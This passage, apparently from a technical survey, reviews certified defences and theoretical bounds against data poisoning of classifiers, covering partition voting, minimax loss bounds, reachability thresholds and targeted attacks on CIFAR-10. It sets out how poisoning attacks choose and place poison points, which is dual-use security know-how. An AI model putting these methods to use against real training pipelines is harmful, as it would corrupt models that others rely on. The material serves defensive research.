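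Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. They trained the models with stronger data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Each model then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB. Making the parts correspondingly smaller roughly doubled the amount of poison DPA could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB. Another defence, based on nearest neighbours, had seemed far more robust than DPA, but DPA did about as well once its models used the same image features. Both results fit the conjecture, though the experiments didn't test whether some other defence could beat the N/n limit.

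*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that certificates based on partition voting can require thousands of models, all of which must run for every prediction, and thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs.

DPA counts a model as corrupted if its part of the training data contains even one altered example, although many models could withstand several. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. The combined certificates are much tighter, and splitting the data into a few parts with robust models can work better than splitting it into many small parts. But the exact calculation applies only to very wide neural networks and attackers who change only labels, so it doesn't cover crafted features.

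*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) uses a single random subsample instead of voting. One of its learners draws a small sample from half of the data, uses it to form candidate hypotheses, and chooses among them with the other half. If the hypothesis class has a VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility) of 10 and the attacker controls 0.01% of the data, the sample has 158 examples and very probably contains no poison. The attacker can't target the sample because it is drawn at random.

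### Why the conjecture may overstate indiscriminate attacks

Suya and colleagues give two reasons why the conjecture may be too pessimistic about attacks that only add points to raise the overall error. One is that each test example has its own lethal dose and may need different poison points. Averaging the doses over a test set in effect assumes that one poison set can cause all these errors at once. In the task with means of ±2, poison that makes a learner misclassify points just right of the boundary moves the boundary to the right, so it can't also make the learner misclassify points on the left.

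The other reason is that adding examples is a weaker attack than replacing them. Blanc shows that, for models with fixed answers, an attacker who may replace a share η of the examples can force an error of 2η, compared with η/(1−η) in the malicious noise model. At a 2.9% noise rate, these errors are 5.8% and 3%.

Suya and colleagues support their case with figures for CIFAR-10, where DPA with 500 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% at ε = 0.5%, or 250 poison images among 50,000. The best attack they cite, from 2023, uses six times as much poison (ε = 3%) and lowers a network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. They think an unknown attack is unlikely to reduce accuracy to zero at ε = 0.5%.

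But the 0% is weak evidence about the task because it follows from the number of parts. With 500 models, 250 altered votes are enough to undo even a unanimous decision, whatever the dataset. To certify anything at ε = 3%, DPA would need at least 3,000 parts with about 17 images each, fewer than two per class. A certified accuracy of 0% means that the method gives no guarantee at that budget, not that an attack exists. The 81% comes from a single network trained the ordinary way, without a certificate. As far as these figures show, the most damaging attack at 3% could lower the accuracy of ordinary training to any level between 81% and zero.

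The conjecture also can't explain why the damage depends on where poisoning points are allowed. Suya and colleagues note that n depends only on the clean data, so it stays the same when the permitted region grows. Yet the damage on MNIST 1–7 grew steadily when they widened the range of pixel values allowed in poisoned images. A learner that discarded every image with a pixel value above 1 would avoid this entire increase without losing any clean images.

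## Upper bounds on the damage any attack can do

Voting-based certificates hold wherever the poison points lie, but they apply only to learners that split their training data. For a single linear classifier trained in the ordinary way, Steinhardt and colleagues derived a bound that depends on the region where poison points are permitted. The bound covers every poison set in that region, so computing it doesn't require finding the best attack.

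### From test error to a single worst point

Let θ stand for a linear model, meaning its w and b together, and let L(θ; S) be its average hinge loss over a set S. Suppose the learner trains on clean and poisoned data and returns the model θ̂. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the test error of θ̂ is at most its test loss. With enough data, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training points. Adding the loss on the poison can only increase this, because no loss is negative:

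test error ≤ test loss ≈ L(θ̂; clean) ≤ L(θ̂; clean) + ε · L(θ̂; poison).

The last expression is the training objective, and θ̂ is the model that minimises it. The worst case over all attacks is therefore at most about

M = max over poison sets in C, min over θ, of L(θ; clean) + ε · L(θ; poison).

In M the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Swapping the max and the min reverses the order, so the learner commits to a model and the attacker then chooses poison against it. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the swapped value is at least M. It is also much easier to compute, because the best attack on a fixed model puts all the poison at the permitted point with the highest loss. This gives

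The damage M that any attack can do satisfies M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = L(θ; clean) + ε · max over (x, y) in C of ℓ(θ; x, y). Here L(θ; clean) is the model's loss on the clean data, ε is the poisoning fraction, C is the set of points the attacker may add, and ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss on a single point.

Any model θ gives a valid bound, even one a learner would never return. A dataset can therefore be certified by finding one model that has low loss on the clean data and doesn't have high loss on any point the attacker is allowed to add. Whatever the attacker adds, the trained model's combined loss on the clean and poisoned data is no higher than this model's, so its loss on the clean data can't be high either.

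If the learner uses L2 regularisation, U includes the additional term (1 + ε)(λ/2)‖w‖². With logistic loss, a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so the bound on the error is the bound on the loss divided by 0.69.

### An algorithm that returns a bound and an attack

U is convex in θ whatever the shape of the permitted region, even if the region is a set of separate points. Steinhardt and colleagues minimise it with an online learning algorithm that starts from the zero model and repeats three steps εn times:

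1. Find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model.
2. Compute U for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far as U*.
3. Add the point to the attack. Then move the model a small step in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss at that point, and shrink the weights if they exceed a fixed length ρ.

For an SVM, the first step is to find the permitted point with the lowest y(w·x). With the sphere and slab filters, this is a small quadratic program for each label.

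The run produces an upper bound, U*, and a set of εn poison points. A learner that trains on those points has a combined loss of at most M, so M lies between that loss and U*. U* exceeds that loss by at most the algorithm's average regret, which is the extra loss per round that its models incurred compared with the best single model in hindsight. With a suitable step size, average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn). The algorithm runs for εn rounds, which is about 3,900 for a 30% budget on MNIST 1–7 but only 54 for a 3% budget on Dogfish, so the guarantee is much weaker on Dogfish.

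The attack's combined training loss matches the bound, but its test error may not, and most of the problems with these bounds come from that difference.

### The two approximations

The certificate relies on two approximations, one of which is that the test loss equals the loss on the clean training points. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this one with a standard result. If the weights have length at most ρ and the feature vectors have length at most R, then with 95% probability the two losses differ by at most about 0.028ρR for a training set the size of MNIST 1–7 and 0.076ρR for one the size of Dogfish. The product ρR is the largest score the model can give any example, leaving out the bias. If it is 5, the possible gaps are 0.14 and 0.38, which are large for a bound on an error rate, so the certificate relies on the real gap being much smaller.

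It isn't always small on Dogfish. A bound on the training loss also doesn't rule out attacks that overfit to the test photographs, as the attacks in the seven-dataset comparison did.

The other approximation is needed only for learners that filter their data. A filter removes some clean points as well as poison, but the derivation assumes the learner keeps all the clean points. This matters little if the filter removes few of them, or only unimportant ones. Steinhardt and colleagues set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data when they illustrate the sphere and slab filters. If the experiments used the same thresholds, the filters discarded at least 30% of the clean points, so the approximation may not be harmless.

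The calculation also requires the clean data, which a developer under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, rather than for guaranteeing the accuracy of a deployed model.

### Results with an oracle filter

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the learner an "oracle" filter, which combines the sphere and slab filters and uses the true class means. At a 30% budget, the certified upper bound on the error is 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish. The 4% mentioned earlier is the highest test error that any of their attacks reached on either dataset, so it is a lower bound on the worst case.

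30% poison can't push the error above 7% because the oracle has prior knowledge. Without it, a learner can't in general guarantee an error below about half the budget. A bound of 0.07 at ε = 0.3 means that some linear model has a loss of at most 0.07/0.3 = 0.23, and so a margin of at least 0.77, on every permitted point. Every poison point that passes the filter therefore has the label a good classifier would give it. The same calculation for Dogfish gives a margin of at least 0.67.

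An undefended learner can't get such a certificate. If the attacker can give the same x either label, then under any model at least one of the two labels has a hinge loss of at least 1, so U is always at least ε plus the clean loss.

Except at small budgets, the learner fitted the poison almost perfectly on both image datasets, so nearly all of the combined loss came from clean data and the bound on the clean loss was nearly exact. The algorithm's attack put most of its points close to a single location on the edge of the permitted region. It did considerably more damage than adding copies of clean points with flipped labels or moving poison points by gradient ascent on the test loss, which seemed to get stuck in local maxima.

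The oracle filter protected text data much less. IMDB's error rose from 12% to 23% at a 3% budget. The upper bounds for IMDB and Enron were also far above what the attacks achieved. Finding the most damaging document with whole-number word counts is an integer program that takes a lot of computation. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the whole-number rule for the upper bound, which is valid because it only enlarges the region. The attack still needed whole-number counts, so they used an approximate integer solver on Enron and random rounding on IMDB, which was too large for the solver. The upper bounds are therefore loose, and so are the lower bounds given by the attacks.

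### When the filter learns from poisoned data

When the filter estimates the class means from poisoned data, the permitted region depends on the attack, and the worst poison set is no longer concentrated at a single point. For an SVM with the sphere and slab filters, Steinhardt and colleagues show that four locations are enough, two for each class. In each class, the poison at one location has positive hinge loss and affects the model's weights directly, while the poison at the other has zero hinge loss and only shifts the class mean. If the share of poison at each location is fixed, the most damaging locations depend only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four locations, the two clean class means and the weights. They can be found by solving a semidefinite program over the 7 × 7 matrix of these inner products.

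The guarantee is weaker than with a fixed region. The average of two allowed poison sets may not be allowed, so the upper bound may no longer match the damage the attack does. Steinhardt and colleagues also choose the shares at the four locations by random sampling. This can miss the true maximum, which an upper bound requires, though probably not by much because only three of the numbers are free.

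| Dataset | Budget (%) | Hinge loss on clean test data, before → after | Test error, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 30 | 0.03 → 0.69 | 1 → 40 |
| Dogfish | 30 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 1 → 22 |

The 40% error on MNIST 1–7 is almost six times the 7% certified for the oracle filter at the same budget. Steinhardt and colleagues find that training loss on MNIST 1–7 is at most 0.12 at budgets up to 5%.

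Testing with a general-purpose attack would have missed most of this collapse. On MNIST 1–7 with a 30% budget, Koh and colleagues' influence attack raised the error by 7.5 points if they kept updating the filter during the attack and 1.1 points if they didn't, compared with 39 points for the semidefinite program. They suggest that poor tuning, a bad starting point or a weakness in the method could explain the difference.

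### A bound from the clean model alone

Suya and colleagues derive a simpler bound, which they use to connect the theory to Sep, SD and Size. Since U(θ) is a valid bound for every θ, one can skip the minimisation and use the model that the learner would get from clean data. Call its weights w_c. Its loss on a poison point depends on how far the point lies on the wrong side of its boundary, and Suya and colleagues bound that distance by the projected size of the permitted region. For hinge loss, their theorem becomes

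error after the optimal attack ≤ clean loss + ε(1 + Size),

with Size measured along w_c. High separation and low spread give the clean data large margins, which reduces the first term, and a small permitted region reduces the second. The theorem is about distributions, so it doesn't need the approximation of test loss by training loss. That approximation returns as soon as someone estimates the clean loss from a sample.

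The step from distance to Size requires the clean boundary to pass through the permitted region, a condition that appears in the proof but not in the theorem. Without it, a narrow region far from the boundary would have a small Size, but a point in it could still have a huge loss. The condition holds for an undefended learner whose region contains all the clean data, if the clean model predicts both labels on those data.

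How small must the region be for this bound to say anything? With two classes of equal size, the average clean margin is Sep/2, so the clean hinge loss is at least 1 − Sep/2. The whole bound is then at least

1 + ε + ε · Size − Sep/2,

which exceeds 100% whenever Sep/Size is below 2ε. At a 3% budget, the cutoff is 0.06. The theorem therefore can't certify anything for Dogfish, where Sep/Size is 0.05, or for a balanced dataset with Enron's ratio of 0.01. It could certify something for MNIST 1–7, where the ratio is 0.23.

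Part of this comes from overestimating the worst loss. If the boundary runs through the middle of the region, the farthest point is Size/2 away, not Size. Using the true worst loss lowers the cutoff from 2ε to ε. This is the same threshold at which the attacker could reverse the classifier in the Gaussian example, so below it the bound along that direction fails because of a real vulnerability.

### How loose the bounds are

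Suya and colleagues computed the minimised bound for an undefended SVM on two datasets at a 3% budget by running 30,000 steps of an algorithm similar to the one above.

| Dataset | Base error (%) | Highest error from known attacks (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 20.1 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 8.7 | 34.9 |

The bounds rank the two datasets correctly, but judged by the bounds alone, both would count as vulnerable. The true worst case for MNIST 1–7 could be anywhere from 3.6% to about 20%. For Dogfish, the fairest comparison is with the 6.5% error on the clean training photographs, because the bound limits the loss on those. The 31.8% error on the test photographs is just under the bound, but training loss is no longer a good approximation of test loss there.

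With the oracle filter, by contrast, the bound for MNIST 1–7 was 7% at ten times the budget. The learners also limit the weights differently, but the main change is the permitted region. Without a filter, the attacker may submit any image with pixels in [0,1] under either label.

We can compute every quantity in the Gaussian task, so it shows where the slack in the upper bound comes from. This example uses means of ±2, σ = 1, a 3% poisoning budget, an unconstrained weight, no regularisation and a permitted region of [−6, 6].

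| Bound | Weight | Clean loss | Loss charged to each poison point | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, using Size | 2.34 | 0.058 | 29.1 | 93% |
| Clean model, using the true worst point | 2.34 | 0.058 | 15.1 | 51% |
| Model that minimises U | 0.76 | 0.112 | 5.5 | 28% |

Swapping the max and the min does not loosen the bound here. If the attacker puts half of the poison at (−6, +1) and half at (6, −1), the learner returns exactly the model in the last row, with a combined loss of 0.278, the highest training loss any attack can reach. But that model's boundary is still at zero, so its error is 2.3%, the same as without poison.

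Of the 27.8 points in the bound, 16.6 are loss on the poison, which does not count toward test error. Another 8.9 are the excess of hinge loss over the error rate on clean examples, mostly from correctly classified examples with margins below 1. The remaining 2.3 are actual mistakes. A different attack, with all the poison at x = 0.1 and label −1, moves the boundary by about 0.29 and raises the error to 2.7%, about a tenth of the bound.

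Suya and colleagues attribute the slack on the benchmarks to the gap between the surrogate loss and the error rate. They suspect that the best possible attacks fall well short of the bounds. The loss on the poison probably also accounts for a large part of the slack. Poison far on the wrong side of the boundary is hard to fit, so its loss stays high even after training. With the oracle filter, the learner could fit the poison, and this part of the slack nearly vanished.

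Weak attacks could also account for some of the gap. On MNIST 1–7, neither number reveals how much.

### What the bound-minimising weights change

The model that minimises U usually fits the clean data less well than the clean model does, but has a lower loss on the worst permitted point. In the Gaussian task, the only way to lower that loss is to shrink the weight. With many features, the weight vector can also change direction, so that the model relies less on features the attacker can vary widely.

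This is why Sep/Size more than doubled when Suya and colleagues projected onto the bound-minimising weights. Sep/SD changed much less, rising from 6.25 to 6.51 on MNIST 1–7 and falling from 5.14 to 4.43 on Dogfish. To estimate how the change in Sep/Size affects the bound, we can scale each model so that the average clean margin is 1 and assume classes of equal size. The worst permitted point then has a hinge loss of at least 1 + Size/Sep, and the poison contributes at least 3% of that to the bound.

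| Dataset | Sep/Size, clean weights | Poison's share of the bound | Sep/Size, bound-minimising weights | Poison's share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 0.23 | 16 points | 0.52 | 9 points |
| Dogfish | 0.05 | 63 points | 0.19 | 19 points |

On Dogfish, changing the direction turns a useless bound into a weak one. Sep/Size along the clean weights can therefore make a dataset look more vulnerable than it is, since another direction may separate the classes nearly as well and leave the attacker less room. This kind of certificate fails on an undefended dataset only if no direction has a Sep/Size above ε, at least when the classes are balanced.

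### Tighter certificates since 2024

More recent methods bound the parameters that training can produce instead of the training loss. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* computes, at each step of gradient descent, an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could cause. It then bounds the worst loss on each test example over all models within those intervals, so it does not need to assume that test and training loss agree. The method applies to neural networks as well as linear models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) develops the approach into a common framework for poisoning, data deletion and privacy.

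The intervals also loosen the bound. Each test example is evaluated on its own worst-case model, although the attacker has to settle on one model for all of them. If poison can move a boundary slightly to the left or to the right, the bound counts the mistakes from both shifts. The intervals also widen as training goes on. Subtracting an update between 0.1 and 0.3 from a parameter between 1 and 2 gives a wider range, from 0.7 to 1.9, even if high parameter values always come with large updates that would narrow it. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) notes that this often makes the bounds diverge. It instead solves each training step exactly, as a mixed-integer program, and relaxes only the set of possible parameters between steps.

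*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies kernel SVMs without following the training steps. It uses the conditions that a trained SVM must satisfy to express training and attack as one mixed-integer linear program. The method certifies one test point at a time and relaxes the effect of the poison on the kernel, the table of similarities between examples. It suits targeted attacks better than indiscriminate ones, because adding up the results over a test set again allows a different worst-case attack for each point.

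Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the relaxations. They write the attacker's changes, every gradient step and the number of test mistakes as a single optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver's upper bound on the number of test mistakes is a certificate that no attack can cause more. When the best attack found reaches that bound, it gives the exact worst-case test error. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm also returns an attack and a bound, but for the training loss. The new certificate holds only for one set of initial parameters and one order of the training data, and it assumes the attacker replaces or alters training points instead of adding them.

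The exact method scales poorly. Sosnin and colleagues trained single-layer linear models on three datasets with 80 to 320 training examples. On Halfmoons, an artificial task with 100 training points, the solver could prove its attacks optimal within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, the certificate was still valid but no longer exact. The older relaxation methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. By comparison, a 3% attack on MNIST 1–7 would involve about 390 poison points with 784 adjustable features each.

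## How many poison points a chosen bad model requires

The bounds so far limit the damage that a given poisoning budget can do. One can also fix a bad model and ask how many poison points would make training produce it. Attackers who use the KKT or model-targeted attack must choose such a model as their target, and knowing this number can rule out some targets before they run the attack.

### When clean and poison gradients cancel

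Let θ_b be the bad model. For a convex loss, θ_b minimises the training objective L(θ; clean) + ε · L(θ; poison) exactly when the gradients of its two terms cancel:

∇L(θ_b; clean) + ε · ∇L(θ_b; poison) = 0.

At the chosen bad model θ_b, the poison's gradient must cancel the clean data's gradient, which pushes the learner away from θ_b. The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues and the gradient cancelling attack of Lu and colleagues both search for poison that meets this condition, though in a neural network a zero gradient does not guarantee that training will end at θ_b.

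Two models with identical predictions can require very different amounts of poison. In the Gaussian task with means of ±2, σ = 1 and a permitted region of [−6, 6], all models with b = 0 and a negative weight make the same predictions and have an error of 97.72%. For an SVM without regularisation, the amounts of poison required are as follows.

| Weight of the bad model | Clean hinge loss | Strongest pull of one poison point | Budget required |
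|---|---|---|---|
| −1/6 | 1.3 | 6 | 33% |
| −0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 100% |
| −2.34 | 5.7 | 0.43 | 470% |

The clean data exert a pull of about 2 in all three cases. A poison point pulls in proportion to its distance from the boundary, but only while its margin under the bad model is below 1. With a weight of −2.34, a wrongly labelled point at 6 has a margin of 14, so it has no pull.

The cheapest of the three models also has the lowest clean loss, and this holds more generally. Suya and colleagues proved in 2020 that after T points of their model-targeted attack, some model along the way lies within

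(α(T) + clean loss of θ_b − clean loss of the clean model) / (γT)

of the target. Here the clean losses are totals over the training set, α(T) grows like log T, and γ is a constant that depends on the target. The distance is the largest amount by which the model's loss on any permitted point exceeds the target's. The printed theorem omits the difference in regularisation penalty between the two models, which the proof includes.

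The experiment used a linear SVM on MNIST 1–7. An older method for making bad models flips the labels of training points that the clean model fits badly, copies those points several times and trains on the result. Updating the model while choosing the points gives bad models with about the same test error but a lower clean loss. The table shows how many points the attack needed to come equally close to each target model.

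| Intended test error | Clean loss, older recipe | Clean loss, newer recipe | Points, older recipe | Points, newer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,255 | 1,767 | 2,170 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 4,941 | 3,233 | 5,810 | 2,432 |
| 15% | 5,428 | 4,642 | 6,762 | 3,206 |

The 10% row gives the fairest comparison because its two targets have almost identical test accuracies (88.8% and 88.9%). The target with a third less clean loss needed fewer than half as many points. Clean loss alone doesn't determine the number, though, since the older 10% model took 1.8 times as many points as the newer 15% model despite a similar clean loss. The number also depends on how strongly permitted points can pull at the target, as in the Gaussian task.

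### A floor on the number of points

Suya and colleagues also derived a minimum budget for reaching θ_b exactly. Let P(θ) be the regularisation penalty, which L already includes. For any rival model θ,

ε ≥ [L(θ_b; clean) − L(θ; clean)] / [max over (x, y) in C of (ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_b; x, y)) + P(θ) − P(θ_b)].

The ratio's numerator is how much lower the rival's loss is than θ_b's on the clean data. The denominator is the most that one poison point can reduce this gap. Multiplying the ratio by the number of clean points gives a lower bound on the number of poison points. With fewer points, the rival still has a lower total loss, so training can't return θ_b. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, and the highest one is the most informative.

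For the reversed classifier with weight −1/6, one possible rival is the model with w = 0 and b = 0, whose hinge loss is 1 on every point. The rival's advantage on the clean data is 1.33 − 1 = 0.33. A poison point at (−6, +1) has loss 1 under the rival and 0 under the bad model, so the floor is 33%, which equals the budget in the table. The same rival also gives the exact budget in the other two rows. With the clean model as the rival, the advantage grows to 1.28, but a single poison point can offset 15.1, so the floor drops to 8.5%.

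This argument is closely related to the minimax bound. Since θ_b's loss on a poison point is never negative, one can leave it out of the denominator. The inequality then implies that the clean loss of any model the attacker can reach is at most U(θ).

Suya and colleagues computed lower bounds on the number of poison points for real datasets, using the intermediate models of their own attack as comparison models. The target models for MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish have a given overall test error. Those for Adult misclassify every member of one cluster of low-income people, so the Adult results provide little information about overall error.

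| Dataset | Bad model | Points the attack used | Floor on points | Floor as a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 6.7% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 29.6% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 37.7% |
| Dogfish | 10% error | 32 | 15 | 0.8% |
| Dogfish | 20% error | 89 | 45 | 2.5% |
| Dogfish | 30% error | 169 | 83 | 4.6% |
| Adult | Cluster 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 10.6% |
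| Adult | Cluster 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 11.7% |
| Adult | Cluster 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 11.9% |

The MNIST 1–7 counts are lower than those for the older recipe in the previous table, although the targets and stopping rule appear to be the same. Suya and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Bad models require far fewer poison points on Dogfish than on MNIST 1–7, which is consistent with the measured damage, though the attacks overfit the test photographs used to measure the Dogfish errors. On Adult, the attack used at most 16% more points than the lower bound, so it was close to optimal for those targets. On the other two datasets, it used 1.3 to 2.1 times the lower bound. Suya and colleagues found that the highest lower bound came from the middle of each run, so running the attack for longer would not raise it. They suspect that the gap arises because the attack uses more points than necessary,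 but models that the attack never visits might still give a higher lower bound.

Each lower bound on the number of poison points applies to only one target model. The bound is 4,904 points for the model with 15% error from the older recipe, but the attack came close to the newer 15% model with 3,206. Ruling out a 15% error on MNIST 1–7 would require the smallest lower bound over all models with at least that much error, which nobody has computed. The bound also applies only to reproducing θ_b exactly, and the version for models close to θ_b is weaker.

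Suya and colleagues report no lower bounds on the number of poison points for logistic regression because they could only approximate the largest loss difference in the denominator. Underestimating it would make the bound too high to be valid.

### The reachability threshold τ

Lu and colleagues' 2023 threshold avoids both the search for rivals and the attack. Treat the bias as the weight on a constant feature equal to 1, and take the component of the cancellation equation along the bad model's own weights w_b. Under logistic loss, an example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m), which, as in the discussion of single-point attacks, never falls below −0.278. Poison can therefore offset at most 0.278ε, and

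ε ≥ τ = max(0, w_b · ∇L(w_b; clean) / 0.278).

Computing τ takes one gradient over the clean data. Suya and colleagues' lower bound equals τ when the comparison model is w_b scaled down very slightly.

A budget of τ is also enough to produce w_b for a two-class linear model with no regularisation and no limit on feature values, as long as w_b · ∇L(w_b; clean) is not zero. For hinge loss, the constant is 1. For least-squares regression, τ is always zero, which agrees with Hoang's single-point result.

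Lu and colleagues illustrate τ with three clean examples: positives at x = 1 and x = −1, and a negative at x = 0. Logistic regression learns w = 0 and b = ln 2, because a point's position doesn't help a linear model here and positives outnumber negatives two to one. The target w = 0 and b = 2 ln 2 makes the same predictions with more confidence. The clean gradient along b is 2/15, so τ = 1.386 × 0.133 / 0.278, or about 66%. Counting points gives nearly the same answer. A bias of 2 ln 2 means odds of four to one, which requires two more positives at x = 0, or 67% of the clean data.

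If the target is instead b = ½ ln 2, the product w_b · ∇L is negative and τ is zero. Lu and colleagues conclude that any budget suffices, but their poison point has a huge value in the constant feature, which is always 1 for a real example. With that feature fixed at 1, the poison has to lower the odds from 2 to 1.41, which takes a budget of 13.8%. Their general theorem accounts for the permitted region and also gives 13.8%, but the τ in their experiments is computed without that region.

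On an artificial dataset with two features, they confirmed that gradient cancelling brought logistic regression from 100% accuracy to 0% only when the budget reached τ. For larger tasks, they made bad models by overwriting trained weights, then tried to reproduce those models by poisoning the training data. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

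| Task and learner | Loss in the bad model itself | τ | Budget 3% | Budget 10% | Budget 100% | Budget τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| MNIST, CNN | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
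| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

At a budget of τ, the poisoned models lost almost as much accuracy as their targets, but most of that loss occurred at much smaller budgets. Logistic regression lost 90% as much accuracy as its target at a 10% budget, which is less than a tenth of τ. So τ is the budget that reproduces a particular model, and an attacker who only wants to raise the error can do well with far less.

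The values in the table are also not guaranteed lower bounds, because Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant, which matched the results better. The constant that gives a valid lower bound is about four times larger for ten classes and eleven times larger for 200. Using it would lower the first τ in the table from 115% to about 29%.

Halving the target model's weights reduces the number of poison points needed to reach it without changing its accuracy. For logistic regression on MNIST, this lowered τ from 115% to 54% and raised the loss at a 3% poisoning budget from 23.0 points to 44.1. An attacker does better by targeting less confident models, as the Gaussian example suggests.

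Restricting where poison points can lie weakens the attack. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss for logistic regression at a 10% budget fell from 63.8 points to 26.8, and even a 100% budget caused a loss of only 29.0 points. The CNN's accuracy loss at a 3% budget fell from 9.6 points to 5.9. The value of τ does not capture these reductions.

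### Single test points

The same question arises for targeted attacks, where a bad model is any model that gives one test point the wrong label. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 attacks on 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10. Each attack replaced 1% of the training images with faintly altered copies to get a specific wrong label. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

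Results from clean training alone predicted how hard a test image was to attack. The predictor was the share of correct predictions for that image across all 40 epochs of 100 training runs. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. The model's final confidence did not separate hard images from easy ones.

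Comparing the two extremes makes the predictor look stronger than it is. Over 200 randomly chosen images, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for the same attack and −0.51 for another. The predictor failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the attack succeeded more often on the high-scoring images (66%) than on the low-scoring ones (25%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

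Two other measures depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance δ is the size of the smallest single gradient step from the clean model's weights that makes the model give that label. The second measure, τ, uses the model after this step as w_b in its formula. In eight of the ten classes, each measure was higher on average for the wrong label that was hardest to induce than for the easiest, but the differences were mostly smaller than the spread between images. Average τ ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the attacker's 1%, which fits the high success rates. Xu and colleagues print a different constant in τ than Lu and colleagues do. If Xu and colleagues computed τ as printed, their values are about 36% too low, though the ranking of labels is unaffected.

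*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can change only training labels. It defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the attacker's label. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so an efficient method that works for all datasets probably doesn't exist.

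The proof encodes vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Each vertex becomes a training point with its own feature and a negative label. Each edge becomes a positive point with the features of its two vertices plus one feature shared by all edges. The test point has only the shared feature, and the attacker wants it to be classified as negative. If neither vertex of an edge has a changed label, the scores of both vertices and of the test point are negative, so the edge point can't be classified as positive. The attacker therefore has to change at least one label for each edge, and changing the labels of a smallest vertex cover does this with the fewest changes.

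The construction needs a feature for every vertex, so the result concerns tasks with many features. In practice, one can compute lower and upper bounds on the number of poison points needed. The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into parts, solving each exactly as a mixed-integer program, and adding the answers. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, training a classifier that gives the test point this label, and counting the original training points it misclassifies.

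| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 |
| Essays, neural-network features | 11,678 | 0 | 351 |
| Emotion in text, neural-network features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is wide, and on 11 of the 15 datasets the average lower bound is below one label. Making the label changes behind the upper bound doesn't always produce the attacker's intended result. After retraining on the changed digits data, the test point received the attacker's label only 17% of the time, because a classifier that fits the changed labels exists but training may not return it.

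### From single points to overall error

Per-point thresholds can give an upper bound on how much poisoning increases overall error. A poison set that causes k new errors must be large enough to cause each of them on its own. So if the true minimum budget for every test point were known, the error increase at budget ε could be no larger than the share of points with a minimum of at most ε. Like other per-point bounds, this one may be loose.

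Neither set of results gives those minimums. The τ of Xu and colleagues applies to one convenient bad model per test point, and another may need fewer poison points. The label-change count requires a perfect fit, so when classes overlap it includes every training point that even the best linear classifier gets wrong. A trained SVM may change its prediction after far fewer changes. The count does give a lower bound for a learner that minimises training mistakes. If the best classifier makes e mistakes on the clean data and the count is r, an attacker who adds points needs at least r − e of them.

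The clean-training score might still help find the test points that an indiscriminate attack would flip first, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### The predictors side by side

For a linear SVM on MNIST 1–7 at a 3% budget, Sep/SD and Sep/Size place the task among the robust ones, and the minimax bound caps the error at about 20%. With this budget, the lower bound on poison points rules out one particular model with 5% error. These results differ in kind and in how much work they take to obtain.

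| Predictor | What it needs | Cost | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
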